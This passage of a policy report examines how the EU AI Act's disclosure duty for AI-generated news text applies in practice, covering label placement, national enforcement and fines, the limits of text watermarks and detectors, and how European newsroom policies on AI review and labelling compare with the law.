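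### Five placements

**A web article.** The official documents largely settle this case. The label belongs at the start, above the text or near the headline, where no pop-up covers it. If AI wrote only one paragraph, the Code lets the publisher label only that paragraph. If AI also wrote the headline and nobody checked it, the headline needs a disclosure on the homepage too, because readers may see it there first.

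The Guidelines make clear that an unreviewed AI summary above a human-written article needs a label, but they don't specify its exact position. The top of the summary box is the natural place, because a label above the whole page would wrongly suggest that AI had also written the article. If the reader has to open the box to see the summary, a button marked "Read AI-generated summary" gives the information in time.

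Neither the Guidelines nor the Code mentions push alerts. The Code's special rule for short text covers "single words or brief phrases", but most alerts are full sentences. A notice that the app showed when the reader switched on alerts months earlier is a weak substitute for a label, because the reader first sees each new text on the lock screen. Starting the alert with "AI-written:" takes eleven characters, and the label stays visible if the phone cuts off the end of a long alert.

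**A newsletter.** The official documents do not discuss newsletters either, but how the general rules apply is fairly clear. If AI wrote the whole issue, the label belongs at the top. If it wrote only some of the items, each of those needs a label. A notice in the welcome email is not enough, because a subscriber may forward an issue to someone who never received that email. The label should include words as well as an icon, because many email programs block images. A subject line that AI wrote and nobody reviewed raises the same problem as an alert if the line itself informs readers.

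On a printed page, the label should be beside the article's headline. The Code mentions the colophon as a possible position, but only one "at the beginning of the text". Orrick's summary omits that condition, which could lead a newspaper to put the label in its usual colophon on an inside page. Someone who turns straight to an article on page 14 would miss it. A printed QR code can link to more detail but cannot replace the label, because scanning it requires a device and an extra step.

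### Text read aloud

Article 50(5) applies when software reads a published AI text aloud, and the Commission accepts an audible disclosure for text. Smart speaker listeners cannot see the label on the web page, so the audio should begin with a sentence such as "AI generated this article." But the Code's rules on spoken disclaimers cover only deep fakes, and Bontcheva and colleagues leave an audio version of the icon to a future task force.

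The announcement "You are listening to an AI voice" would not be enough, because listeners could assume that a journalist wrote the words. If the voice imitates a real presenter, the recording may also be a deep fake. It would then need a disclosure even if an editor had reviewed the article, since the review exemption covers only text.

The text duty may not cover an AI-written radio bulletin that a human presenter reads and the station never publishes in writing. Orrick quotes the Commission's definition of text as characters or numbers that people can read. Listeners receive no text under that definition, so a broadcaster could argue that the duty does not apply. But listeners have the same interest as readers in knowing who wrote the news.

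### Labels on redistributed text

Text loses its label easily. If a newspaper's website adds the label through its page design, the feed that sends the headline and article to a news app will not include the label. In such cases, the Commission expects deployers to take proportionate steps, which can include display settings and contracts with distributors.

PPC Land reports that the Commission's page on the icons requires them to stay visible when people reshare or download the content. That page only summarises the rules and refers readers to the Code for details, and the Code is less strict. It requires signatories to embed the label in the content or use an equivalent display, but only to make their best efforts to account for onward distribution. This is more realistic for text, because publishers can't stop readers from copying paragraphs into a forum without the label.

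A publisher can do more with its regular partners. The simplest method is to make the label the first words of the article, so that it appears wherever the text does. The publisher could also send the label in a separate field of the feed, but it would then need a contract requiring the partner to display that field, and it should check how the article appears in the partner's app.

Some social networks offer their own AI labels. For deep fakes, the Commission lets deployers rely on a very large platform's label if it is clear and distinguishable. It does not say the same about text, although there is no obvious reason to treat text differently. The platform's label might not appear when someone shares the post elsewhere, so the publisher should also include the disclosure in the text of the post.

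If a partner removes the label in breach of its contract, the publisher can argue that it took proportionate steps. That argument is much weaker if the publisher learns of the removal and keeps supplying unreviewed AI text without doing anything about it.

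## Who enforces the duty and what they can detect

National authorities can fine a publisher that omits a required label. In practice, a fine depends on whether the publisher's country has an authority with the necessary powers and whether that authority can show that AI produced the text and nobody reviewed it.

### Supervisors, fines and complaints

Each member state must appoint at least one market surveillance authority, and these authorities supervise nearly all publishers. The European Commission's AI Office has a much smaller role. According to the Commission's Guidelines, it supervises the text duty only where the same company provides a general-purpose AI model, provides the system built on it, and deploys that system. On its question-and-answer page, the Commission adds AI systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. A search company that uses its own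 model to publish news summaries would probably answer to the AI Office, while a newspaper that pays to use the same model would answer to a national authority. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions, bodies and agencies.

The maximum fine is 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), it is the lower of the two. The publishers in this table are invented, and the last two count as SMEs.

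| Publisher | Annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| International media group | €2 billion | €60 million | €60 million |
| National newspaper company | €200 million | €6 million | €15 million |
| Regional newspaper | €8 million | €240,000 | €240,000 |
| One-person AI news site | €40,000 | €1,200 | €1,200 |

When setting a fine, an authority should consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, whether it was deliberate and how much the publisher cooperated. A newspaper that fails to label one summary of a council meeting should therefore be fined far less than the maximum. For the smallest sites, the maximum may be too low to deter breaches. But it applies to each fine, so repeated breaches could cost more.

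EU institutions and agencies face fines of up to 750,000 euros. Germany's implementing law, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), rules out fines against the country's public bodies. A German civil protection agency that posts unreviewed AI-generated warnings without a label therefore breaches the duty but cannot be fined.

Under Article 85 of the Act, anyone with grounds to believe that a publisher has broken the rules can complain to a market surveillance authority, even if they are not a victim of the breach. In Germany, readers can write to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for telecommunications and energy, which is the central complaints office. It forwards the complaint to the right authority and tells the reader which one.

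The German law provides for complaints that are sufficiently precise and give adequate reasons. A reader would probably need to send a link, a dated screenshot and some sign of AI use, such as a chatbot's reply left in the article by mistake. A missing label is weak evidence by itself because, as the Media and Journalism Research Center points out, a person may have written the article, or the article may fall outside the rule or within the exemption.

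### Which countries have an authority

Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025, and most missed the deadline. The Commission keeps a list of single points of contact, the national bodies that deal with the public and with other countries. In March 2026 the list had only eight contacts for the 27 member states (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). A copy on the Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* page includes bodies in Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania. It also includes bodies in Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, but their designations were not yet final. The entries for Germany, Hungary, Romania and the Netherlands are blank.

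An authority on the list may not yet be able to fine anyone. Cullen International's *Status of national AI laws across Europe* (2026) counted Ireland among ten countries whose implementing laws were still proposals in June. Those proposals contain the authorities' powers and the rules on penalties.

By September, many more countries had at least chosen their authorities. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) maps 72 bodies, 41 of them market surveillance authorities, across the 27 member states and three neighbouring countries. Sixty of the entries rest on primary sources such as laws and decrees. Only Bulgaria and Iceland had no defined structure. The map shows which bodies have a role, but not whether they have the staff or legal powers to carry it out.

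**Germany** has had an implementing law since 29 July 2026, when the Bundesnetzagentur became the general market surveillance authority, with full powers to investigate and fine (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). News media come under separate arrangements, which are not yet complete.

In the **Netherlands**, Cabas Arráiz's map shows the data protection authority (AP) as the main supervisor. But the Dutch implementing law was one of the ten that were still proposals in June. Unless parliament has since passed it, the AP cannot yet fully carry out that role.

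Hungary and Romania were both missing from the Commission's list in the spring, but they aren't among the undefined countries on the September map or the eight that Cabas Arráiz classes as having one central supervisor. By elimination, both seem to have divided supervision among several existing bodies. This doesn't establish which of those bodies would deal with a newspaper, or whether that body can already impose a fine.

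The duty to label applies in all these countries, but where no authority has the power to act, a publisher that ignores it risks little more than its reputation. The Commission can bring infringement proceedings against a member state that has failed to designate an authority, though this pressures the government rather than the publisher.

No inquiry, complaint or fine over unlabelled text appears in the Commission's enforcement pages, the German documents or Cabas Arráiz's article. None of these is a register of cases, so they may omit some. National authorities must report to the Commission every year, and their first reports should provide more complete information.

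### Whether media regulators have a role

Most of the eight bodies on the Commission's list have little to do with journalism. Italy chose its cybersecurity agency and Latvia its consumer protection centre. Lithuania, Cyprus and Slovenia chose communications regulators, which are somewhat closer to the media.

Germany did the most to keep the general authority from supervising the press. Under section 2(8) of its law, authorities chosen by the federal states supervise media service providers that use AI for journalism or advertising. The states had pressed for this. The Staatskanzlei Rheinland-Pfalz, the state chancellery that set out their position in comments on the bill, quoted the media authorities' argument that private media need a supervisor independent of government and that no existing market surveillance authority was.

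The states plan to give the job to their media authorities, which already regulate private broadcasting. Their draft treaty, the Senat von Berlin's *Neunter Staatsvertrag zur Änderung medienrechtlicher Staatsverträge* (2026), was still unsigned in August, and the heads of the state governments were aiming to sign it by January 2027. The state parliaments must then approve it, so it is very unlikely to be in force in December 2026. Federal law leaves oversight of newspapers' use of AI to state authorities, but the treaty can't appoint them until it is in force. In the meantime, a state could appoint one through its own law.

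Under the draft, a media authority could open proceedings against a newspaper or magazine only after hearing the German Press Council, the self-regulatory body of the press. The Council's opinion would bind the authority as long as the Council stayed within the legal limits of its discretion. Journalists and publishers would therefore often decide whether a newspaper's review was good enough. This would keep a public authority from having to decide how carefully an editor should read, though critics might say that the industry would be judging itself.

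The safeguard also covers the online versions of printed publications. A news site that has never had a print edition gets no Press Council hearing under this clause, even if its editors work to the same standards.

### Proving that AI wrote it and nobody checked

An authority can tell from reading an unlabelled article that it has been published and concerns a matter of public interest, such as a hospital closure, but not how the newspaper produced it. To establish a breach, the authority has to answer three further questions.

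Machine-readable marks and detection software can help show whether AI generated or altered a text. So can evidence such as a chatbot's reply left in the article, an account from a former employee or the newspaper's own admission.

A chatbot's mark in an article does not prove that the newspaper used AI. If a ministry drafted a press release with a chatbot and a newspaper printed it word for word, the article would contain the mark even though the newspaper used no AI and is not the deployer. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) says that the company's watermark holds no information about the user or the organisation.

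The authority would usually need evidence from inside the newsroom to determine whether anyone reviewed an AI-written article, because no mark or detector can show this. An editor might spend an hour checking the article and change only two words, leaving any watermark intact.

The Act does not specify who bears the burden of proof. Germany applies its rules of criminal procedure to fines under the Act, which suggests that the German authority must prove every element of a breach and that the publisher gets the benefit of any doubt.

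Detection software alone would do little to help an authority find breaches. Suppose an authority scans 10,000 unlabelled news articles, of which AI wrote 1,000. Editors properly reviewed 950 of those, so only the other 50 break the law. If the software detects 80% of the AI texts, whether reviewed or not, and wrongly flags 1% of the human-written ones, it flags 800 AI articles and 90 human ones. Only 40 of these 890 articles break the law, so the authority would have to question newsrooms about more than twenty articles, on average, to find one breach.

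### What the marks in AI text can show

The marking duty now covers older AI systems as well as new ones. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has explained its marking method in some detail.

A language model writes one word at a time and often has several equally good choices for the next, such as "grey" or "overcast" for a cold day. Normally it picks among them at random, but with a watermark, the choice depends on a secret key and the few preceding words. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can test whether the words fit the pattern more often than chance would explain. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024.

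A watermark is much easier to detect in a long text than in a short one. As a simplified example, suppose the watermark's key favours one of two equally good words at each choice. A person who does not know the key will match it about half the time. If a text matches at 140 out of 200 choices, the odds of that happening by chance are below one in ten million. If a short text matches at the same rate, 14 out of 20, the odds are about one in seventeen, which is far too weak as evidence to support a fine.

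News is hard to watermark this way because the method depends on free choices of wording, and names, dates, vote counts and quotations leave none. A report on a municipal budget would therefore carry a weaker watermark than a travel essay of the same length. News alerts are also usually too short for the Code to require a watermark.

In August, Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who used Claude to clean up, translate or format their own drafts could mark them with an AI signature. Anthropic's explanation supports this for translation, because Claude chooses every word of a translation. The warning is mostly too strong for light proofreading, because nearly all the words are still the press officer's and Claude's corrections may be too few to detect. When Claude edits a draft heavily, the watermark cannot show whether Claude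 wrote the text or edited it.

Axios also described the marks as applying to models launched after 2 August, which is now out of date. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models with text watermarks, including several older ones. For six of them, the mark may be unreliable if the user changes certain settings that control how the model picks words.

The table compares what the watermark can detect with what the law requires, assuming each text is on a matter of public interest. The detection column is based on Anthropic's description, which gives no error rates.

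| What happened to the text | Would the watermark show up? | Is a label due? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude wrote a long article, and someone only corrected the spelling | Probably | Yes |
| Claude wrote a long article, and an editor checked the facts and changed a few words | Probably | No |
| Claude wrote a 40-word alert that nobody checked | Probably not | Yes |
| Claude translated a long article, and nobody checked the translation | Probably | Probably |
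| Claude corrected only the commas in a reporter's article | Probably not | Probably not |
| A reporter replaced every word of Claude's draft | No | Probably not |

A positive result is still fairly good evidence that Claude had some part in a long text. The United Nations University (UNU) argues that false alarms on human writing are less likely than people assume, because watermarked texts are a tiny share of everything a model might plausibly write. A negative result is much weaker evidence that a text was written without AI, because the author may have paraphrased the text or used another company's model, whose output Anthropic's key cannot detect. An authority would need access to each provider's detector. Anthropic's is still in private preview, but regulators and media organisations are among those that can apply to use it.

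Commercial detection software works without a key. It looks for habits of style, such as favourite words and sentence patterns, so it can be used on any model's text. It may be good enough to estimate how much AI text newspapers publish overall, as some audits do. Using it to accuse one newspaper over one article is much riskier, since some people write in the same style. The Media and Journalism Research Center considers detection too unreliable to use in its own study, and says outsiders cannot establish whether an outlet complies.

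### What an authority may ask a newsroom

The decisive evidence is inside the newsroom, so an authority that takes the duty seriously will want to look there. Authorities can request information, and they also have the general powers of EU market surveillance law, which the legislature designed mainly for product safety. In Germany, these powers include entering business premises during normal working hours, so inspectors could in theory visit a newspaper over a missing label.

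The AI Act contains no general exception for journalism. *KI-VO und DSGVO* (2026), a presentation from the Institute of European Media Law (EMR), contrasts the Act with data protection law, whose media privilege covers research, publication and archiving for journalistic purposes. The German implementing law restricts data collection that would endanger sources, but only for data held by public bodies. Its section on powers has no matching clause for private newspapers.

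Newspapers therefore have to rely on other protections. Article 4 of the EMFA prohibits member states from forcing media service providers to reveal their sources, except in narrow cases that normally need prior approval from a court or another independent authority. It does not expressly protect every draft. Some drafts may contain nothing confidential, but an early version of an article about police corruption might identify an informant through a detail that the editor later removed.

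An authority can avoid most of these conflicts by asking for the least sensitive evidence first. It could ask whether the newspaper used AI for a particular article, who approved the final version and when, and what the reviewer checked. If doubts remain, the newspaper could provide a version history with the confidential passages blacked out. An authority would probably never need a reporter's notes to decide whether an article needed a label.

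An authority could also abuse its power to choose which articles to investigate. It can open an inquiry on its own initiative, so one under political influence could repeatedly question a newspaper about its coverage of the government. Even without a fine, answering would take up the newspaper's time and might make its staff more cautious. This is the best argument for independent media supervision. Ireland's point of contact, by contrast, is a government minister, though a different Irish body might deal with newspapers.

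### AI news sites without editors

Websites that produce AI articles in bulk and have no editors are the publishers that most clearly need to label their text. The case against them should be easier to prove than one against a newspaper. If a site publishes 500 articles a day under invented names, and some still contain chatbot replies, an authority has good evidence of both AI use and missing review. Sites that remove such traces are harder to find, so any count of bulk AI sites will be too low.

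The main difficulty is reaching the operator, since many sites of this kind could give no name or address. EU market surveillance law lets authorities demand information that helps establish who owns a website, but this achieves little if the owner registered it under a false name through a company outside the Union.

An operator on another continent whose site is in German and advertises German shops would find it hard to deny that it foresees readers in the EU. But a German authority may be unable in practice to collect a fine from an operator whose country does not help. The authority can have access to a website restricted only to eliminate a serious risk, and a missing label on an article about pensions would hardly qualify. Article 50(4) also does not require social networks and hosting companies to remove the unlabelled articles they carry.

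In Germany, it is unclear which authority would take the case. The media authorities' planned role covers only media service providers. If software chooses the topics, writes the articles and posts them, the operator may lack the effective control over content that the EMFA requires of such providers. If so, the case would go to the Bundesnetzagentur. If the operator picks the topics, it looks more like a media service provider, and the media authority would be in charge.

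Watermarks may not help much either. Operators who want to avoid detection can have a second model paraphrase each article, or run their own copy of a freely available model with the watermark switched off. Both steps take little effort when the whole process is automated.

Even a successful case might change little. The one-person site in the table above would face a fine of at most 1,200 euros for a breach, possibly less than the authority spent identifying its owner. An order to label the articles would help readers more, but the owner could move them to a new web address the same day.

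## How European newsrooms read the duty

Researchers, like the authorities, have trouble seeing how newsrooms apply the text duty because editors review articles privately before publication. Researchers can read what an outlet publishes about its use of AI or ask its editors what they do. The Media and Journalism Research Center, a non-profit that studies media ownership and governance, has begun a study that does both.

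### The Media and Journalism Research Center's study

The Media and Journalism Research Center's project description, *AI transparency in European news media* (2026), outlines a study whose main question is how European news organisations interpret and apply the text duty, and how visible their arrangements are to the public. The researchers also want to know how practice differs between countries and types of owner, and how it changes during the rule's first year. They use three sources of evidence.

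| Source | What the researchers record | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Legal mapping | The supervisory authority, national guidance, the route for complaints, press council rules and known signatories of the Code of Practice | How newsrooms respond |
| Outlet audit | Public AI policies, statements about review and responsibility, labels in sampled articles, and AI features for readers | What happens before publication |
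| Survey and interviews | Where the newsroom uses AI, who can reject or rewrite a text, who is responsible, and when the outlet relies on the review exemption | Whether the answers are accurate |

The Center considers its main contribution to be the comparison between the audit and the newsrooms' own accounts. For example, a newspaper's website might promise that an editor checks all AI text, while its night editor says in an interview that phone alerts go out automatically. Only someone who had both the website and the interview would notice the contradiction.

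Outlets take part in the survey and interviews voluntarily and can remain anonymous. Anonymity should make editors more candid, but the outlets with the weakest review have the least reason to respond, so the survey may make European newsrooms look more careful than they are.

The first stage covers a small group of outlets in each of Hungary, Romania and Germany. Two researchers examine every outlet independently, which also tests the questions. If one reads a legal notice and records the editor-in-chief as responsible for AI text, while the other records "cannot determine", either the question or the notice is unclear. The Media and Journalism Research Center treats the amount of uncertainty as a finding because it indicates how hard an outlet's arrangements are for readers to understand.

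If the first stage works, the Center proposes to add Slovakia, Bulgaria, Greece, Italy, Poland, Spain and the Netherlands, bringing the total to ten. Each national sample would have the same mix of public broadcasters, leading private outlets, politically owned or state-aligned outlets, online-only media, regional and local media, a news agency and an aggregator. This would make the countries easier to compare, but the sample would not represent all European media. It would also leave out Lithuania, where four news organisations have signed the Code.

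The study has no direct baseline, because the Center put its project page online on 12 August 2026, ten days after the duty began to apply. The researchers plan to ask newsrooms whether the rule changed anything, but the answers will depend on editors' memories. Archived web pages could show whether a newsroom's published policy changed, but not why.

### Why the study alleges no breaches

The Center does not use AI detection software or draw conclusions from an article's style. Even a perfect detector could not show whether an outlet complied, because an AI-written article needs no label if someone has properly reviewed it.

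An article without a label may be lawful, so the Center will report only that it observed no disclosure in the sample. It will not say that AI text went unlabelled unless the outlet itself has established that AI produced it.

It also does not treat a missing AI policy as a violation, because the Act does not require outlets to publish one. Some outlets label more than the law requires, so it does not treat a label as an admission of weak editing.

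Because of this caution, the study can't estimate how often outlets breach the duty. A site that publishes unreviewed AI text and lies about it could look the same in the data as a careful newspaper. But the alternative, accusing outlets without proof, would be unfair and would probably discourage newsrooms from taking part.

The Center planned a first report for November 2026, covering regulation in each country, early findings on what outlets publish about themselves, and the research instrument. It does not seem to have appeared by early December, so the number of outlets, the level of agreement between the two researchers, and the findings are not yet known. The Center plans a comparative report and an open dataset for 2027.

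### Other research since September 2026

Readers' accounts offer some indirect evidence of how common labels are. Simon (2026) reported on 10 November in *AI is becoming an information gateway* that on average 24% of respondents in nine countries had seen a label in the past week saying that content was made with AI. About 20% had seen a bullet-point news summary by AI.

These figures suggest that AI labels are no longer rare, but they are a poor measure of the text duty's effect. The question about labels was not limited to text, and people may miss or forget labels. The survey also can't measure how much AI text had no label, because readers could not have known that AI wrote it.

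A few publishers have automated much more of their work than the established press. The Reuters Institute's *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents*, from October 2026, describes five outlets in the United States, Canada, Croatia and Italy that use AI systems to research, write and fact-check. The outlets in Croatia and Italy are directly subject to the AI Act. A fact-check by a second AI system does not count as human review, so an outlet cannot use the exemption for texts that no person has examined and must label them.

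### What outlets promise to disclose

The best comparison of newsroom policies, Schell's *AI transparency in journalism* (2024), predates the duty. Schell examined 13 AI policies to find out at what level of AI use outlets promise to tell their readers. Schell works for the Austrian news agency APA, one of the organisations compared.

Almost all the outlets said they would not publish AI-generated or AI-modified content without editorial review. They disagreed much more about labels. The table includes six European outlets from Schell's comparison. Those outlets may have revised their policies since December 2024. The table also includes the guidelines of SWI swissinfo.ch (2025), the international online service of Swiss public broadcasting, and the practice of the Financial Times. *Tricky Trade-Offs on a Transparency Spectrum* (Lohn and Simon, 2025) examines the Financial Times's practice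 through interviews and internal documents.

| Outlet | Type and country | When it discloses AI use |
|---|---|---|
| dpa | News agency, Germany | When AI alone generated the content |
| Bayerischer Rundfunk | Public broadcaster, Germany | When the content is largely automated |
| *Der Spiegel* | News magazine, Germany | When AI plays a significant role |
| *Aftonbladet* | Daily newspaper, Sweden | When AI has a considerable impact on the journalism |
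| APA | News agency, Austria | Depending on the degree of automation |
| ANP | News agency, Netherlands | When the editorial team considers it appropriate |
| SWI swissinfo.ch | Public online service, Switzerland | In cases chosen by the chief editors |
| *Financial Times* | Daily newspaper, United Kingdom | More prominently when the system is more autonomous and editors check less |

None of these outlets says that its normal editing exempts all its AI text from disclosure. Some editors might still think the exemption covers everything their newsroom publishes, but promise labels because readers expect them.

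The first five outlets decide whether to disclose AI use mainly by how much AI contributed, whereas the duty under the Act depends on whether someone reviewed the text. The two tests can lead to opposite results. The examples below are illustrative and assume that the text is on a matter of public interest and that a publisher holds editorial responsibility.

| Text | AI Act | dpa's threshold | *Der Spiegel*'s threshold |
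|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes a whole court report, and an editor checks every fact but changes nothing | No label | Label | Label |
| AI writes one paragraph of a reporter's article, and nobody checks it | Label | No label | Unclear |
| AI writes a summary and publishes it without a check | Label | Label | Label |

The first row shows how outlets can go beyond the law by labelling the court report. The report is wholly AI-generated, but it has passed a proper review, so the Act does not require a label.

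In the second row, the outlet's threshold is less strict than the law. The outlet's promise to review all AI text should prevent this case, because a reviewed paragraph would need no label under either test. But if the review fails, the Act requires a label that a rule based on AI's share of the work does not. An outlet could fix this by stating in its policy that any unreviewed AI text needs a label, however short.

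Schell thought that, on a superficial reading, media companies' own rules were far stricter than the Act. That is right for reviewed text. If the outlets keep their promises, nearly all their AI text is reviewed, so the text duty would rarely apply to them and most AI labels in the established press would be voluntary.

The *Financial Times* comes closest to the Act's own test because it bases its labels on the degree of human oversight. It labels features with no human in the loop more strongly than AI-assisted work that a journalist has edited. Lohn and Simon describe this as a spectrum, so a reviewed text can still have a modest disclosure, whereas the Act either requires disclosure or doesn't.

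They identify nine factors that influence what the newspaper discloses, including legal requirements, human oversight, commercial sensitivities and design constraints. The managers described consistent labelling across the site, especially on mobile, as a challenge. A publisher can weigh these factors freely when a label is voluntary, but if the text duty applies, too little space on the mobile page is not a valid reason to leave out the label.

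The study has some limits as evidence of daily practice. It rests on 13 interviews with 12 senior managers and specialists between May and July 2025. Lohn was the newspaper's product director for AI, which gave the researchers unusual access, but they interviewed no reporters or sub-editors, who might have described how the rules work when the newsroom is busy. The newspaper is also British, although the text duty applies to what it publishes for readers in the EU.

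**Editors' discretion.** ANP leaves the decision to its editorial team, and SWI swissinfo.ch leaves it to its chief editors. The Swedish publishers' guidelines that Schell discusses refer to AI with a significant journalistic impact, but they too let each media company decide what that means.

Discretion lets editors respond to new tools without rewriting the policy. But it also makes the policy hard to check, since a reader who sees no label cannot know which rule the editors applied. This is a practical problem for a news agency's clients, because a newspaper that receives an unlabelled ANP report cannot infer from the policy that it was produced without AI. The threshold dpa uses does not help much either, because an unlabelled report could still contain some AI text.

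Swissinfo's guidelines don't require a label for the use of a spell-checker or software that helps adapt a text from one language to another. By contrast, the Associated Press, an American agency, was trying out AI for uses that included translation, summaries and headlines, and required a label only for machine translation. Neither rule would be enough by itself under the AI Act, which probably requires a label for both unreviewed translations and unreviewed summaries.

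Two of Swissinfo's disclosure methods would also be inadequate where the text duty applies. One is a fold-out information box that explains the use of AI in an article. The box can add detail, but because readers have to open it, something outside it must already say that AI wrote the text. The other is an explanation of AI use in Swissinfo's social media profiles. Someone who sees a single post in a feed would miss that explanation, and it would not tell them which posts AI had written.

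### Broad promises and restrictive rules

Other outlets make more general promises. The BBC says it will help users understand why and how it uses AI, and Reuters says it will try to make its AI use explainable. ORF, Austria's public broadcaster, encourages all its employees to use AI in their daily work and guarantees its audience in its *KI-Guidelines* that it will always use AI transparently.

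Taken literally, ORF's guarantee goes well beyond Article 50(4), because it has no exception for reviewed text. But "transparently" could mean a label on each article, a general page about AI or an answer to anyone who asks. Only a label on the article would satisfy the text duty if the article was unreviewed.

Some outlets tried to avoid the problem by restricting generative AI. In 2024 the *Guardian* allowed it only in exceptional cases and after approval. APA banned AI-generated passages from its text reports in 2023, but by the end of 2024 it was preparing the more permissive rule in the table. Schell expected other restrictive policies to loosen in the same way.

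A newsroom's ban on AI-generated text makes the disclosure duty irrelevant only if everyone follows the ban. The Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, based on interviews with 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics in 13 countries, describes organisations where journalists use tools such as ChatGPT without any formal policy or oversight. An editor there may approve an article without knowing that AI drafted it.

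Such an article might still qualify for the exemption. Neither the Act nor the Commission's definition of editorial control requires the editor to know about the AI. An editor who questions the sources and rewrites a weak passage has exercised that control either way. But editors often trust a reporter's figures because they assume the reporter looked them up. If a chatbot supplied the figures, that trust is misplaced, and the editor may approve the text without a check that the Commission would accept.

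### Whether the Act changed the policies

None of the policies in the table is known to have changed because of Article 50(4). They were all in place or in preparation before the duty applied, and dpa's guidelines date from April 2023, when the AI Act was still being negotiated. APA revised its rules in 2024, the year the Act became law, but Schell does not give the Act as the reason. At the *Financial Times*, legal requirements were among the nine factors, but the interviews took place a year before the duty began to apply in August 2026.

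The lack of visible change has two plausible explanations. Publishers may have decided that their existing rules already met the Act, which would be reasonable if they do review all AI text. They may also have changed internal procedures without revising their public policies. A comparison of public documents cannot distinguish between these explanations, but the Center's survey could help.

The media law researcher Krisztina Rozgonyi expects the Act to matter more for small outlets. In the Journalism Funders Forum's *Transparency as an Obligation* (2026), Rozgonyi says that this may be the time for them to write down their editorial policies, and that each person's responsibilities must be clear. A local newspaper with three journalists may never have needed a written rule about who approves an article, because everyone in the office knows.

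The Act does not require such a document, but the advice is sensible because a small outlet without written rules would find it harder to explain its routine to an authority.

Rozgonyi also counts regular, professional editorial practice as editorial control. This is the closest any of these experts comes to saying that existing editing exempts everything, and it fits the Guidelines, which let media companies rely on their existing procedures. This reasoning holds only if the AI text goes through those procedures, and automated summaries and alerts often exist because nobody has time to edit them.

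### How well the promise of review holds up

Nearly every newsroom the Reuters Institute interviewed saw human oversight as its main safeguard for AI content. The exemption from the disclosure duty also depends on human oversight, so if that oversight weakens, more text needs a label.

The written policies offer limited help. *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism*, by the Center for News, Technology & Innovation, reviewed 30 research papers, three of which covered a combined 97 distinct newsroom policies. Outlets with policies generally prioritized transparency, human supervision and checking AI output, but few explained how to put these principles into practice or set up clear oversight. Some referred to "appropriate" uses of AI without defining them. A policy that requires only "appropriate review" of AI text leaves an editor unsure whether to check every quotation.

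CNTI notes that policies change faster than researchers can study them, so some of these newsrooms may now have better rules. The finding is still a reason to be cautious about outlets that say they review everything.

Workload is another difficulty. Annika Ruoranen, formerly responsible for AI governance at the Finnish public broadcaster YLE, told the Reuters Institute that the middle managers who have to oversee AI are already overloaded with daily work. When reviewers at the Indian news site Scroll became fatigued, it limited how much AI-assisted text its staff have to review. European outlets could do the same. They would produce less than AI makes possible, but their editors would have enough time for a check that counts under the Guidelines.

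Veronika Macurova Krizova, who is in charge of responsible AI at Czech Television and took part in the working groups on the Code, has doubts about how the exemption will work in practice. Many AI tools link to sources beside their claims, and Macurova Krizova points out that it is easy not to open the links. An editor can see twelve links in a draft, assume that the sources support it, and approve it. The article then seems well sourced, but nobody has checked whether the sources contain the facts.

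Experiments give this worry some support. The Reuters Institute describes three studies by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave with 1,372 participants in total. Participants adopted AI answers even when the researchers had deliberately made them wrong, and their confidence still rose. The Institute does not describe the participants as journalists, and experienced editors may be more sceptical. But editors also read hundreds of AI texts, most of them correct, which could make them less alert to errors.

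Some newsrooms are adding checks across large numbers of texts. Kasper Lindskow, head of AI at the Danish publisher JP/Politikens, argues that people should review individual texts and also look for patterns across the whole output. James Fletcher of the BBC gives the example of translations that use male pronouns too often, a pattern that would be clear from 10,000 articles but could not be established from one.

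Such checks can improve every later article, but they do not qualify a publisher for the exemption, because each text must meet the condition separately. A publisher that shifted its editors from reading individual articles to monitoring the system might catch more errors overall but still have to label more of its output. Lindskow proposes pattern checks in addition to reading individual articles, which avoids this problem if the newsroom has enough people to do both.

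### Simplified versions of the exemption

Many editors will learn about the exemption from a government announcement or a trade article rather than from the Guidelines. These summaries leave out details that can change how a newsroom acts.

The German federal government says in *Neue Transparenzpflichten für KI in Deutschland* that journalistic articles need no label if they undergo adequate checks before publication and an editorial office takes responsibility. This includes both conditions and the need to check before publication, but the word "adequate" doesn't make clear that the Commission expects a fact-check. A newspaper relying on the announcement alone might think that a quick read was enough.

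Hartung's *Auch die KI hat ihre Grenzen*, an article on German media policy, says that the duty does not apply if a human has checked the text and takes editorial responsibility. Although this seems to require one person to do both, the Guidelines allow a sub-editor to review the text while the publishing company holds the responsibility. No journalist therefore has to accept personal legal responsibility for an AI text to exempt it.

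The EMFA defines editorial responsibility as effective control over the selection and organisation of content. The Journalism Funders Forum wrongly says that it defines editorial control. An outlet that used the EMFA's definition for the review condition might conclude that deciding which AI articles to run was enough, but the Guidelines also require someone to engage with the substance of each article. The EU icon is voluntary, although the Forum says that outlets must label AI text with certain icons.

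These simplifications may explain why two newspapers could follow quite different procedures and both believe they comply, but they don't prove that newsrooms are misapplying the rule.

### Press councils and journalists' organisations

The German Press Council (Deutscher Presserat) decided in September 2024 that its code also applies to AI-generated content. According to its *Redaktionen auch für KI-generierte Inhalte ethisch verantwortlich* (2024), anyone who commits to the code is ethically responsible for all editorial content, however they produced it. The Council saw no need then to add a duty to label AI text.

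The code is therefore stricter than the AI Act in one respect and looser in another. If a newspaper publishes a clearly labelled but unreviewed AI report that falsely accuses a mayor of taking bribes, it satisfies the text duty but remains ethically responsible for the accusation. If it publishes an accurate AI report without review or a label, it breaches the Act, but the Council's decision creates no separate labelling offence under the code.

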